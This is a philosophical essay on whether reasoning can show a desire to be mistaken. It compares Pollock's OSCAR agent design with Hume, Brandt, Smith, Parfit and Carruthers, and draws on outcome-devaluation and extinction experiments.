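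Hitchcock's counterexample is an emergency in which people must ration a limited supply to survive. For example, a castaway with one bottle of water might have a strong desire to drink it and a weak desire to save it, although saving it has a much higher expected value. If she follows the stronger desire, she drinks. Pollock seems to think that in a fully rational agent, reasoning would dispel the desire to drink. Hitchcock objects that keeping the desire but overriding it would also seem rational.

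Hitchcock is right that a desire's strength can fail to match its value. An optative disposition has to produce a desire before the agent has calculated anything, so the desire's strength can reflect only how urgent that kind of need has usually been. Evolution could not have adjusted the castaway's thirst to the number of days before a ship arrives.

Ending her desire wouldn't help for long either. Her body would still be short of water, so the disposition would produce the desire again a moment later, and she would have to repeat the same reasoning all day. It would be much easier to decide once that she will drink at sunset. She also needs to notice how thirsty she is becoming, since at some point she ought to drink.

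Pollock could reply that his first rule doesn't require her thirst to disappear. Her goal of relieving her thirst is suitable, even though drinking now is a bad way to pursue it. The example therefore counts against his account of how desires lead to action, but not against his rule about unsuitable goals.

That rule still seems stronger than rationality requires. An agent that reliably overrides its bad desires already gives its reasoning final control, as Pollock's definition of full rationality demands. The advantages of ending those desires are practical. In people, a lingering desire can be unpleasant and distracting, and a tired person may act on it. But OSCAR plans and acts only on what its reasoner accepts, so a defeated desire would do it little harm. Whether an agent should bother to end a desire it can override depends on how much harm the desire does.

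### When should an agent stop checking?

An agent can discover that a desire is mistaken by thinking of an argument it had missed, even if it has learned nothing new about the world. Pollock calls such reasoning "doubly defeasible", because either new information or further thought can overturn a conclusion. He shows that an agent with a sufficiently rich logic will never run out of arguments to construct, so the rover can never be certain that it has finished checking a desire.

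A fully rational agent also can't wait until it is certain that a desire is suitable. Pollock makes this point about combining plans. The search for possible interference between two plans has no definite end, and an agent may need to start acting before it could finish searching. If it assumes there is no interference and keeps looking for it, it can act in the meantime. An agent that demanded proof that each desire was suitable would have the same problem. A rover with a low battery, for example, might run out of power while it was still checking its desire for power.

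Pollock recommends giving the search for defeaters a "relatively low (but still significant) priority". OSCAR also requires better justification on more serious questions. The rover might choose which stone to photograph on slight evidence, but seek stronger evidence before a drive that could strand it.

Decision theory gives a more exact guide. Suppose, as before, that a trip to the blue-lit charger gains the rover 10 if the charger works and loses it 6 if the charger is faulty, while staying put is worth 0. The rover can radio the base first to find out for certain. If it asks, it will go only if the charger works, so with a probability p that it works the rover can expect 10p. If it doesn't ask, it can expect 10p − 6(1 − p) from going, or 0 from staying, whichever is higher. The difference is the most that the rover should be willing to pay for the answer:

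| Chance that the charger works | Expected value without asking | Expected value if it asks | Most it should pay to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.4 | 9 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.375 | 0 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Checking is most useful when the rover would otherwise be undecided. At a chance of 0.9, it should ask only if the call lowers its payoff by less than 0.6, because the answer probably won't change its decision.

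This calculation also takes time, and the rover can't do another calculation before each one to decide whether to do it. Pollock sees a similar regress if an agent always uses practical reasoning to decide what to think about, since practical reasoning needs beliefs to start from. He therefore gives the agent a default order for its thinking, which it can sometimes change. For example, a student sitting an exam may start by answering the questions in order and then decide to do the easy ones first.

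An agent with this power can also misuse it. Pollock describes a scientist who is tempted to turn to other work when a possible problem for a cherished theory comes up. An agent could protect a cherished desire in the same way, by always finding something more urgent to think about than whether its goal is suitable. Designers can't just forbid such changes of subject, because a scientist stalked by a hungry tiger should stop worrying about the theory. Pollock leaves the right amount of control to experiment.

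In 1991 David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested how often agents should reconsider their plans. Their simulated agents scored points by reaching targets that appeared and vanished on a grid. "Bold" agents finished their current plan before reconsidering it, and "cautious" agents reconsidered much more often. The bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and the cautious ones did better when it changed quickly. This suggests that a rover should re-examine its desire for a particular charger more often in a dust storm than in calm weather.

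### How much of this did Pollock build?

The version of OSCAR described in *The Theoretical Basis*, a chapter of the OSCAR manual, had no optative dispositions. These are quick-and-inflexible modules, and the program had an interface for such modules but didn't contain any. Pollock had fully implemented the lower level of the design, which forms beliefs and has connections for practical cognition and action. The upper level, practical cognition itself, was "not yet fully implemented". Pollock (2007), in *OSCAR*, calls the system "a fully implemented architecture for a cognitive agent", which can give the impression that it was already revising its desires.

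Pollock's *OSCAR* (a different paper with the same main title) largely resolves the conflict. He writes that the architecture had been fully implemented since the early 1990s but was only "the skeleton of an agent". It still needed sensors, equipment for acting on the world, and more rules of inference, including rules for carrying out plans.

OSCAR's reasoner was on average 40 times faster than Otter, a leading theorem-proving program, on 212 problems chosen by the computer scientist Geoff Sutcliffe. It solved 16 problems that Otter couldn't and failed on 3 that Otter solved. OSCAR could also withdraw conclusions, as the rover example requires. In a standard puzzle about a man shot with a loaded gun, it first concluded that he would still be alive later, because things usually stay as they are. It then found an undercutting defeater for that inference and concluded that he would be dead.

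Pollock also built a planner that worked by reasoning, to test whether the idea was feasible. In one demonstration, Horatio is in a library and wants to know both Beethoven's birthday and the time. OSCAR's plan was for Horatio to ask the librarian before walking to the clock, because the walk would take him out of the library. The planner was about ten times slower than a comparable conventional one.

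But Pollock supplied Horatio's goals himself, and the planner didn't evaluate whether they were worth having. It also couldn't compare plans by expected value, and Pollock was still working on a planner that could when he wrote the two papers in which he called OSCAR fully implemented. In the rover's graph, OSCAR could have handled the notice, the inference that the charger was faulty and the effects of a defeater. Somebody would have had to supply the desire at node 1 and the means of calculating node 6. The two rules for desires therefore remained an untested design, though Pollock had built much of what they would need.

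### Agents that drop and form goals

Other researchers did build agents that give up goals. Pollock places OSCAR in the family of belief-desire-intention architectures, which began with Georgeff and Amy Lansky's PRS in 1987. Another member, HOMER, filled in the details of its plans as it carried them out. In theoretical work on such agents, Anand Rao and Georgeff distinguished several degrees of commitment. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also drops an intention if it believes success is impossible. An open-minded agent also drops it if the intended result is no longer one of its goals.

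Suppose a single-minded rover intends to dock at the blue-lit charger. If a rockfall blocks every route, it will give up. But if the charger is faulty, docking is still possible, so the rover will drive to the base and dock at a machine that can't charge it. An open-minded rover would turn back if it no longer had the goal, but the definition of open-mindedness doesn't specify what should make it lose the goal. Pollock's first rule provides an answer.

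Later work on goal reasoning, which David Aha surveyed in 2018, concerns agents that can change their goals while acting. In one common design, goal-driven autonomy, the agent compares what it expects with what it observes. When they differ, it looks for an explanation, forms a new goal in response, and then decides which of its goals to pursue. For example, a rover that docks and finds its battery still draining could conclude that the charger is faulty, form the goal of reporting the fault, and put that goal aside until it has charged somewhere else.

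Such an agent drops and creates goals, and uses reasoning to explain what went wrong. But designers have often written the rules that connect an explanation to a new goal. A rule such as "if a charger is faulty, report it" gives the agent a goal without the agent judging whether it would like the result. In Pollock's terms, this is closer to an optative disposition triggered by a belief than to his second rule. His design is unusual because the agent can argue for and against the conclusion that a goal is suitable.

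Agents built on language models can also remove a goal by reasoning in ordinary language. Many of them keep a written list of tasks, and the model can cross out a task that depends on a charger after reading that the charger is faulty. This doesn't usually change the model's weights, the numbers that training has adjusted, so the dispositions it acquired in training stay the same.

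## Can reasoning show that a desire is mistaken?

Under Pollock's rules, an agent should end a desire once it has judged the goal unsuitable. Philosophers disagree about whether reasoning can reveal a fault in a desire and, if so, what that fault is.

We can compare their answers on an ordinary case. A woman eats chicken salad for dinner and wakes in the night vomiting. *On Valence* (Carruthers, 2023) explains that when a mammal has been badly sick, its brain tends to single out the recently eaten food most likely to have caused the sickness, and one episode can make that food disgusting for weeks. Psychologists call this the Garcia effect. Suppose the real cause was a virus, and the woman believes her doctor when he tells her so. She still can't bear the thought of chicken, and she would feel sick if she forced some down. Is her aversion a mistake?

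### Hume's limit

David Hume held that a passion, his word for desires and emotions, can be called unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief or leads someone to choose means that won't work. Even then, strictly speaking, the belief is at fault. In his example, someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have a finger scratched isn't being unreasonable. Suppose a woman has an aversion to chicken because she wrongly thinks it poisoned her. Hume can call her aversion unreasonable while she holds that belief, but not if it persists after a doctor has convinced her that the chicken didn't make her ill.

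Even when a desire rests on a false belief, it may be wrong to call the desire mistaken. The blog post *desires based on false beliefs* (2010) considers a man who wants someone to suffer for an injury that the other person never did him. If you asked the man whether he would want this even if somebody else had injured him, he would presumably say no. His desire was therefore always conditional on that person having injured him, and learning the truth cancels it without showing that it was wrong. The woman's aversion to chicken isn't conditional in this way, because she recoils from chicken even when she supposes that it did her no harm. She acquired the aversion by associating chicken with sickness, but it doesn't presuppose that chicken made her sick. Desires acquired by conditioning are often like this, which makes them harder for Hume to criticise than a desire for revenge.

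Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, defends a strict version of Hume's psychology. One of its two theses, called "Desire Out? Desire In!", is that reasoning can change a desire only if another desire is among its premises. Someone who wants to be healthy and learns that running is good for the heart can reason her way to wanting to run, but she couldn't do so from the fact about running alone. The thesis applies to creating desires, ending them and changing their strength. Sinhababu thinks a weaker theory would give up Hume's main idea, that reason is the slave of the passions. If beliefs alone could produce desires, reason could "raise an army of new desires" against the old ones.

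Pollock's second rule seems to contradict this thesis. When the rover reasons its way to wanting a map of the crater, its premises are beliefs and stored values, not desires.

Sinhababu could reply that the rover has a hidden desire to like its situation better. Pollock could answer that OSCAR's standing interest in suitable goals is part of how it reasons, and that rules of reasoning can't all be premises. As Lewis Carroll pointed out about logic, if every inference needed a further premise to license it, you would need another premise to license using that one, and you would never reach a conclusion.

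Sinhababu's account of desire offers a way to settle the matter. He holds that a desire necessarily brings pleasure when its satisfaction comes to seem more likely, and displeasure when less likely. People cheer up on learning that they will enjoy tomorrow, so they plausibly have a standing desire to like their lives. OSCAR's standing interest in suitable goals need not produce such feelings.

Sinhababu claims only that his thesis happens to be true of humans, so an engineer could build an agent that violated it. The thesis describes what human reasoning can do, while Pollock's rules set a standard for what reasoning should do. Both could be right, in which case people would sometimes be unable to meet the standard. Pollock knows he always enjoys skiing but doesn't want to go, which is what we would expect if no desire accompanied the belief.

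### From desires to likings

To a large extent, Pollock has only moved the unreasoned starting point from desires to likings. He doesn't derive an agent's basic values from facts about the world, and he complains that philosophers who appeal to "objective goods" have never plausibly explained how an agent could find out about them. So situation-liking, his final standard, is not a product of reasoning. He lets an agent correct it for false or missing beliefs, which is roughly the criticism that Hume allowed of passions.

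Pollock describes someone who smells a dish full of garlic and feels an overwhelming desire to eat it, even though he knows that it won't taste as good as he imagines and that he will regret it when it upsets his stomach. Hume would have no grounds for criticizing this desire, because the man has no false belief, but Pollock criticizes it because the man knows that he won't like the result.

Part of this disagreement is about which states to call desires. *Instrumentalism* (Fehige 2001) examines the doctrine that people can choose means more or less rationally but that their ends can't be rational or irrational. Fehige proposes that something is dear to a person if she would be pleased when she fully represented it to herself, and he suggests asking how she would respond when calm. The garlic lover probably wouldn't be pleased if he fully imagined the disappointing taste and the stomach ache.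 On Fehige's account, he craves the dish, but eating it isn't one of his ends. Pollock would say that the garlic lover has a mistaken desire. Both would advise him not to eat the dish. They would disagree about an experience that is pleasant to think about, however accurately one imagines it, but unpleasant to live through, because Fehige considers how pleasant the thought is and Pollock considers how pleasant the experience itself is.

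### Brandt's repeated exposure to the facts

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), tried to criticise desires using only facts and logic, including desires for things people want for their own sake. He called his method "cognitive psychotherapy", though it requires no therapist. According to Sennett's *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, a person repeatedly calls the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Brandt forbids evaluative language, rewards, the influence of prestigious people and even relaxation exercises, since any of these might change the desire independently of the facts. A desire is rational if it would survive this treatment or be produced by it, and irrational otherwise.

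Brandt's method relies on the psychology of extinction. He thought that we learn many of our desires by association and can unlearn them in corresponding ways. Piper describes three in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*. In counterconditioning, something unpleasant replaces the pleasant thing that created the desire. In inhibition, the pleasant thing stops occurring, as in ordinary extinction. In discrimination, which matters most to Brandt, the person reminds herself how the thing she wants or fears differs from the things she associates with it. Someone who fears all dogs because one bit her in childhood can keep reminding herself how unusual that dog was.

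Brandt traced mistaken desires to false beliefs and untypical examples, among other sources. A man may want to be a stockbroker only because he thinks his parents want him to be financially secure, when they care more about his happiness. Another may follow his culture in looking down on a job he would enjoy. Childhood poverty may leave a drive to pile up money. Piper doubts that reflection would always remove such desires, since a rich man who thinks about his poor childhood may congratulate himself and want wealth even more.

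On Brandt's theory, the woman should take time before lunch each day to picture the virus, the friends who ate the same salad and stayed well, and the hundreds of chicken dinners she has enjoyed. Her aversion is irrational if doing this repeatedly would make it fade.

The test risks condemning almost everything we have learned to want. Every learned desire grew out of particular associations, and a person can always find some difference between the object of the desire and what first made it attractive. Brandt saw this problem, and in a passage Piper quotes he lists a liking for Christmas carols, affection for one's mother and even the desire for one's own happiness among the attitudes at risk. A child comes to love her mother partly through being fed and comforted. If she reminded herself every day as an adult that her mother no longer feeds her, she might conceivably love her a little less,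 but this wouldn't make her love irrational.

Brandt answers that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated reflection would actually diminish it. It is not enough that reflection conceivably could. Piper replies that "would actually" still describes an imagined situation, so Brandt has drawn no real distinction. If he had written "will" instead, we could not judge a desire until we saw whether reflection diminished it.

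Her reply seems too quick. A rubber ball could conceivably shatter if you dropped it, but it wouldn't, whereas a wine glass would, and we know this about a particular glass without dropping it. So Brandt's distinction is real. But it makes the rationality of a daughter's love depend on a psychological prediction. If her love would fade under the treatment, Brandt has to call it irrational.

The test is also too lenient. Sennett points out that, on Brandt's definition, a compulsive eater who fully understands the danger has a rational desire if reflection can't change it, and so does an alcoholic who has lost his family and his job. Brandt accepted the general point, and wrote that desires learned too firmly in childhood to be extinguished count as rational. His definition of relevance adds to the problem, because it counts information as relevant only if it affects the desire. As Piper observes,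 this makes medical findings about the liver irrelevant to a drinker who is unmoved by them. The woman's aversion would be irrational only if it was mild enough for the facts to change it.

Norman Daniels suggested using more powerful techniques on clearly mistaken desires, but then we would have to know which desires were mistaken before applying the test. Sennett considers a third category for desires that are neither rational nor irrational because facts have no effect on them. This describes the alcoholic's craving more naturally than "rational" does, but it still gives us no grounds for criticising the craving.

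It is also doubtful whether the treatment is a form of reasoning. Sennett observes that forming a proper belief doesn't seem to require repetition or ideal timing. The rover needed to read its maintenance notice only once. The woman was persuaded the first time she pictured the virus, so if she has to picture it forty times, she seems to be training herself.

Brandt agreed with Hume that beliefs never motivate anyone without a desire. Piper argues that Brandt's method conflicts with this view. If facts and logic remove a young man's desire to start smoking, then they explain, without help from any desire, why he doesn't smoke. Brandt could reply that the method works by association. That would also make it consistent with Sinhababu's thesis, which covers only changes made by reasoning. But then the method wouldn't show that reasoning can find a desire mistaken.

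The success of real therapies doesn't settle whether reasoning can show that a desire is mistaken. Leder, in *Know Thyself?*, accepts that cognitive behavioural therapy, which aims to replace harmful thoughts and beliefs with better ones, clearly works. But he finds good reason to doubt that it works the way its theory proposes. When a desire changes during therapy that presents the facts, something other than the facts may have changed it.

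### What a better-informed self would want

Other philosophers rely less on psychological technique and ask what a person would want under better conditions. In Henry Sidgwick's version, which Murphy (1999) quotes, the person has "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting the thing would be like. Theories of this kind can also imply that lacking a desire is a mistake. In *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, for example, Cathy doesn't want a cat, but only because she falsely believes that she is allergic to cats. She would very much like one if she knew the truth. Pollock's second rule gives a similar result.

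Pollock objects that knowing one shouldn't have a compulsion doesn't make it go away, so a fully informed person may still desire things he shouldn't. The objection also applies to Brandt. The woman is a mild example, since she knows everything relevant about the chicken and still feels disgusted.

Michael Smith avoids the objection by asking what we would desire if we were fully rational, which requires more than being well informed. As Sinhababu explains, Smith thinks we test a desire by trying to fit it into a more coherent and unified set of desires. The woman likes turkey, enjoys family dinners and has no principle against eating meat. Her disgust at chicken fits with none of this, so a more coherent version of her would probably lack it. Smith holds that if she is rational and comes to believe this, her desires will change to match. Sinhababu rejects this reasoning because none of its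 premises is a desire.

Smith defends the link between judging an option desirable and wanting it in his part of *Dispositional Theories of Value*, a symposium with David Lewis and Mark Johnston. He argues that we deliberate in order to act. If someone could conclude that an option was desirable and coherently add "but so what?", it is hard to see what further consideration could move him. A desire to do whatever is desirable wouldn't help unless it was itself connected to his deliberation. Smith grants that illness, exhaustion or despair can break the link, but he considers a person irrational to the extent that this happens. Pollock likewise judges himself irrational about skiing.

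Checking desires for coherence may not expose every bad one. A gambler's friendships, reading and holidays might all revolve around gambling. His desires would then support one another well, and a desire to stop would be the one that didn't fit. If he is miserable when he gambles, Pollock can criticise his desire to gamble more directly than Smith can.

In *Dispositional theories of value*, his contribution to the symposium, Lewis defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He holds that to value something is to desire to desire it, and that conditions are ideal when we imagine it as fully as possible. An unwilling addict desires the drug but doesn't desire to desire it, so he doesn't value it. This explains, without appealing to liking, why someone may not value what he compulsively desires. The woman could imagine meals with and without chicken and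 ask which desire she would like to have. She would probably want to want chicken again, so her disgust conflicts with her values.

But people can also acquire desires about their desires by conditioning. Someone whose parents shamed her for eating may want not to want food, and imagining a good meal in detail may only deepen the shame.

Pollock's own standard has a similar weakness, because he corrects likings only for false beliefs. Suppose a drug made people like their situation whatever happened to them, and a woman knew exactly what it did. If she took it, her contentment would not rest on a false belief, as contentment in the experience machine does, so by Pollock's standard her situation would be highly likable. Taking the drug would then be a very suitable goal, at least if it didn't shorten her life. Pollock can object to a compulsive desire because it doesn't lead to liking, but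 he has no basis for objecting to a liking that seems misplaced yet rests on no false belief.

### Reasons from the facts

In *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit judges desires by a standard outside the agent. He accepts a value-based theory, on which our reasons to want something are facts about it that make it worth wanting, and desires themselves provide no reasons. If a treatment would save your life, that fact gives you a reason to want it and a reason to take it, even if you don't want it. Parfit thinks desire-based theories seem plausible largely because most of what people want is in some way worth having, so both kinds of theory usually support pursuing it.

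He also distinguishes having a reason from being rational. If you falsely believe that your hotel is on fire, it may be rational for you to jump into the canal, although you have no reason to. A desire can therefore go wrong by failing to fit the facts or by failing to fit the person's own beliefs. The woman's desire to avoid the chicken was rational while she still blamed it, although it had not harmed her. Pollock's contrast between likability and expected likability allows a similar distinction.

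Parfit allows that desires can matter indirectly. Satisfying one may bring pleasure, and frustrating one may be distressing or distracting, and these facts provide reasons. The woman has a reason to avoid chicken tonight, because it would make her feel sick. But her disgust doesn't provide a reason beyond that unpleasantness.

Parfit's theory can account for goals that Pollock's has trouble with. A scientist might hate every hour of the work that leads to a vaccine and die before anyone uses it. Parfit can say that she had excellent reason to want the vaccine because it would save lives. For Pollock, the goal is suitable only if there was enough satisfaction in her own life to make it so.

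Parfit doesn't tell a designer how an agent could discover what is worth wanting, and he thinks nobody can explain the concept of a reason in other terms. An engineer could give a rover a list of worthwhile things, but the rover would not have reasoned its way to that list. It would start from the list, much as Pollock's agent starts from its likings.

### Desires that represent value

Hume's deeper reason for his position was that a passion doesn't represent anything and so can't misrepresent anything. Carruthers denies this in *Pleasure and Desire*, which summarises part of his 2025 book. On his account, a desire represents its object in a way that includes some pleasure, and an aversion does so in a way that includes displeasure. Since he takes pleasure and displeasure to represent adaptive value and disvalue, desires can be correct or incorrect, much as beliefs can. Philosophers usually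 say that beliefs are supposed to fit the world, while desires are supposed to make the world fit them. Carruthers assigns the role of changing the world mainly to intentions, which people form after weighing their desires.

The woman's disgust represents the chicken as bad for her, but the chicken is harmless and nourishing, so the disgust is incorrect. The mechanism that produced it may still be good, since an animal loses less by avoiding several safe foods than by eating the same poison twice.

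Reasoning can sometimes correct such a representation. Carruthers cites evidence that people enjoy a wine more when they expect it to taste good, and notes that jumping out of an aeroplane can be terrifying or exhilarating depending on whether you believe your parachute works. But a representation can also persist after a person stops believing it, just as two equal lines in a visual illusion still look unequal after you measure them. This gives a natural explanation of the garlic lover, who knows the dish is bad for him while his desire continues to represent it as good.

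If Carruthers is right about what desires are, Hume's reason for exempting them from criticism fails. But that doesn't mean an agent should correct every desire that counts as incorrect. The standard for correctness is adaptive value, and a couple's settled wish to have no children might not meet it, no matter how happy their life together was.

### Should she eat the chicken?

Pollock's theory implies that eating chicken tonight for pleasure is an unsuitable goal for the woman, because it will make her feel sick. Correcting her beliefs won't help, since they are already true. Conditioning has changed what she likes as well as what she wants, so her aversion now accurately predicts her experience.

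Getting used to chicken again might still be a suitable goal. Suppose she eats it once a week, the first three meals are each 4 units worse than her usual dinner, and every later one is 1 unit better. If the aversion would otherwise last all year, she loses 12 and gains 49, for a net gain of 37. But aversions of this kind often fade by themselves. If hers would be gone after six weeks anyway, the effort gains her only the three better meals in weeks four to six, for a net loss of 9, so she should wait.

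Defenders of the rival theories could mostly accept this advice, for different reasons. Parfit can count the pleasures and the nausea as facts that bear on what she should do. Hume can't fault her aversion, but if she wants to enjoy family dinners again, she can use reason to work out how. Brandt would first ask whether reflection alone would remove the aversion.

The advice differs more sharply if she doesn't want to enjoy chicken again and doing so would serve none of her other desires. On Sinhababu's view, no amount of reasoning about future pleasure could then make her want to. Pollock thinks that if the aversion would last and the pleasure of the later meals would outweigh the unpleasantness of the first three, she ought to want to overcome it, and that she is irrational if she realizes this and stays indifferent.

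## Why do people keep desires they know to be mistaken?

The woman who can't face chicken at least has a reason to avoid it, since eating it would make her feel sick. People also have desires they can't defend even in this way. Pollock's garlic lover craves a dish he knows he will regret eating. In another of Pollock's examples, someone can't resist a person he is attracted to, although he knows he will regret getting what he wants.

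Skiing is the opposite case. Pollock knows he would enjoy it but doesn't want to go. He therefore breaks his second rule for desires, while the garlic lover breaks the first.

Pollock thinks a desire works much like a prediction that you will like what you desire, and that the same considerations count against both. But a desire can't simply be such a prediction, because then the garlic lover would believe both that he will enjoy the meal and that he won't, and he isn't confused about this.

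### Trouble overriding a module

In *Irrationality and cognition* (2008), Pollock traces practical irrationality to a general difficulty people have in overriding built-in shortcut modules, which are meant to make cognition more efficient. He gave a narrower explanation in an earlier version of the same title, where he blamed a general difficulty in overriding conditioned feature-likings. He presented that version at a conference in 2004, according to the OSCAR Project website.

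The 2004 explanation fits the garlic lover, whose liking for garlicky food comes from years of good meals and survives what he knows about this particular dish. But people also have trouble with impulses they never learned. Someone on a glass floor high above a street may know that it is safe and still badly want to step back. The 2008 explanation can cover this case too, because Pollock's quick-and-inflexible modules include built-in optative dispositions as well as the mechanism that conditions new ones. However, it is less informative because it doesn't specify which module is responsible for a given mistake.

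Both versions concern overriding a desire, but a desire can persist after it is overridden. If the garlic lover walks out of the restaurant still longing for the dish, he has overridden his desire without losing it. Difficulty in overriding would explain why he eats the dish, but not why he goes on wanting it. To explain that, Pollock also needs to assume that reasoning can't change what a module produces. This is plausible, because a module would lose its speed if it had to consult everything the agent knew. In his lecture slides, *Rational Agents*, Pollock pictures a rational agent as a bundle of modules with reasoning on top. In that position, reasoning might be able to override a desire but not prevent it from arising.

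The skiing example fits neither version well, because Pollock has no obvious desire that he would have to override. He might have a default desire to stay at home, but then we would expect him to feel torn. He reports only that his knowledge "for some reason" doesn't make him want to go.

Pollock traces irrational beliefs to the same difficulty. A scientist who turns to other work when a cherished theory is in trouble may be failing to override a desire to keep the theory.

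### Working for unwanted food

Outcome devaluation, a test that Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson introduced in 1981, comes close to testing Pollock's explanation. Psychologists make a reward worthless to an animal to find out whether it is acting from a goal or a habit.

De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe the usual procedure. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for food pellets. Away from the lever, the researchers either let the rats eat pellets until they are full or make them ill after they eat some. The rats then get the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers anything, so they can't learn during the test that it leads to food they no longer like. A rat that presses less must have combined its existing knowledge that the lever produces pellets with its knowledge that it no longer likes them.

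Rats press a lever less for food that has made them ill if their training was moderate, but tend to carry on if it was extensive. In a study Adams published in 1982, rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less once the pellets had made them ill, but rats that had earned 500 did not. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* points out that researchers don't always get this result.

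The overtrained rats support Pollock in one respect, because a fast process keeps running after the animal's valuation has changed. But a habit isn't a desire. An overtrained rat may press a lever for pellets it would refuse to eat, whereas the garlic lover wants his dish and might ask where else he could get it if the restaurant had run out. Habit better explains someone who opens the biscuit tin whenever he passes it, without wanting a biscuit.

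### Can people override their training?

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported a similar effect in people. Their 31 participants learned to press keys for two snacks when they saw certain patterns on a screen. Sixteen trained for one day and fifteen for three. Each participant then ate one of the snacks until it lost its appeal. Those who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing for it.

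De Wit and colleagues tried five times between 2011 and 2016 to show that more training makes people less flexible, and failed each time. Two of the attempts repeated Tricomi's task. In another, 74 Cambridge students could avoid an electric shock to the left or right wrist by pressing a pedal when a white rectangle appeared on that side of a screen. Thirty-six students had two practice trials with each signal, and the other 38 had 33 trials with each. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the student that no more shocks would come there. The extra practice didn't make students more likely to keep pressing the pedal for the disconnected wrist.

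Later teams led by Eva Pool and Rani Gera also failed to reproduce Tricomi's result, but they drew a different conclusion. Most of their participants kept pressing for the snack they had just eaten their fill of, even after one day of training. Both teams suggested that the task creates habits so quickly that further training adds nothing.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected in *The evaluation of devaluation* that many of these people still wanted the snack. They knew that nobody would make them eat it during the test, and they might have wanted to save it for later. So the researchers replaced the food with money. 107 students pressed keys to earn pictures of diamonds and gold bars, which were worth the same amount. Fifty-five students completed two blocks of training in one day, and 52 completed twelve blocks over three days. A message then announced that gold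 would reduce their earnings from then on.

Students pressed much less for gold whether they had trained for one day or three, and the extra training didn't weaken the change. A statistical analysis classed 71 of the 107 students as having clearly adjusted. They included 77 per cent of the students with three days' training and only 56 per cent of those with one, the opposite of what we would expect if practice had made them rigid.

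Students who still rated gold as relatively pleasant adjusted less. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found the same pattern for snacks when they reanalysed the data from Pool's and Gera's teams. The correlations were modest (0.20 to 0.32), so a lingering desire for the reward probably explains only some of the apparent habits. The much better adjustment with money is stronger evidence for their view.

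This counts against Pollock's claim that overriding is generally difficult. Even after three days of practice, the students responded to one message much as the rover responded to its maintenance notice. But gold was an easy case because the students wanted it only for the money, so the message removed their whole reason for wanting it. The smell of garlic makes a hungry man want the dish without giving him a reason that a message could remove.

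People fall back on trained responses when experimenters force them to answer quickly, but the same people respond flexibly when they have more time to prepare. This fits Pollock's theory that agents need fast modules because reasoning takes time.

Laboratory training may also be too short to produce strong habits. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* found no effect of extra training on flexibility either, and suggests that strong habits might take weeks or months of repetition to form. Repetition did make the participants' responses feel more automatic, and those who felt this more strongly made more habitual slips. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) used another standard test, in which responding starts to prevent the reward, but did not detect habit formation.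 Everyday experience suggests that people have strong habits, but experimenters have had great trouble creating them.

Compulsions may be closer to what Pollock had in mind. In an earlier study with the shock task, people with obsessive-compulsive disorder did as well as others after three trials with each signal. After another 30 trials, they pressed more often than others to avoid a shock that could no longer occur. De Wit and colleagues think this may reflect weak goal-directed control rather than unusually fast habit formation, because extra practice didn't create habits in healthy people. If they are right, weak control explains the failure to override compulsions better than strong impulses do, and Pollock was right to look for the fault in overriding.

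### Finding out by tasting

An animal's liking for a food can change without affecting how hard it works for that food. Dickinson and Bernard Balleine studied rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry. When the rats were no longer hungry, they kept pressing as before, unless they had previously eaten that food on a full stomach. Likewise, rats that had learned to press when they weren't hungry didn't press harder when hungry unless they had already eaten the food while hungry.

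Dickinson and Balleine call this incentive learning. A rat seems to store a value for the food and use it when deciding whether to work. Hunger changes how much the rat would enjoy the food, but the stored value changes only when the rat eats the food while hungry. (In the devaluation test, rats that fill up on pellets get this experience, because they go on eating the pellets as their hunger disappears.)

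Dickinson described a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one day and later got ill from drinking too much red wine. The next day he still wanted watermelon and went looking for more. He did not discover that it now disgusted him until he tasted it.

These results support the 2004 version of Pollock's explanation. Rats seem to have something like his evaluative database, and its entries can be out of date until experience corrects them. The same may be true of the garlic lover if he knows about the dish only from a friend's warning. His stored value would still come from the better garlic dishes he has eaten, and the warning might not change it.

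But this can't be the whole explanation. The students in the gold experiment changed what they worked for without first losing any money, so people can revise at least some values through belief alone. Pollock's trouble with skiing isn't due to a lack of experience either, since he has enjoyed it every time he has gone.

### Desires that come back

Even if the garlic lover eats the dish often enough for his desire to fade, the desire may return. Mark Bouton and other psychologists have studied how extinguished responses come back in animals. For example, a rat learns in one box that a tone signals a shock. The researchers then play the tone without the shock in a different box until the rat stops reacting with fear. When they return the rat to the first box and play the tone, it reacts with fear again. An extinguished response can also return because time has passed.

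Bouton concluded that extinction doesn't erase what the animal first learned. The animal also learns something new, roughly that the tone is harmless here, and this depends more on the place and time than the original learning does. If human desires work the same way, the garlic lover could lose his taste for the dish by cooking it every week at home and then want it again on his first evening back at the restaurant.

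The simple conditioning rule can't account for this because it stores only one number for each cue. Brandt's treatment for irrational desires has a related problem because it relies on extinction. A desire that faded while someone reflected in an armchair might return in the situation that first produced it.

Bouton's work supports Pollock's view that conditioned dispositions can persist even when the agent judges them to be mistaken. It also makes their persistence easier to excuse, because if the original learning remains even after repeated disappointment, a single argument is unlikely to remove it.

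### Wanting without liking

Out-of-date likings could explain many mistaken desires, but the neuroscientist Kent Berridge thinks wanting can go wrong even when liking doesn't. He calls the pleasure an animal gets from a reward "liking", and the pull that a reward or its cues exert on the animal "wanting", or incentive salience. He puts "wanting" in quotation marks because it differs from ordinary wanting. As *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* explains, it can be unconscious and needn't involve a goal.

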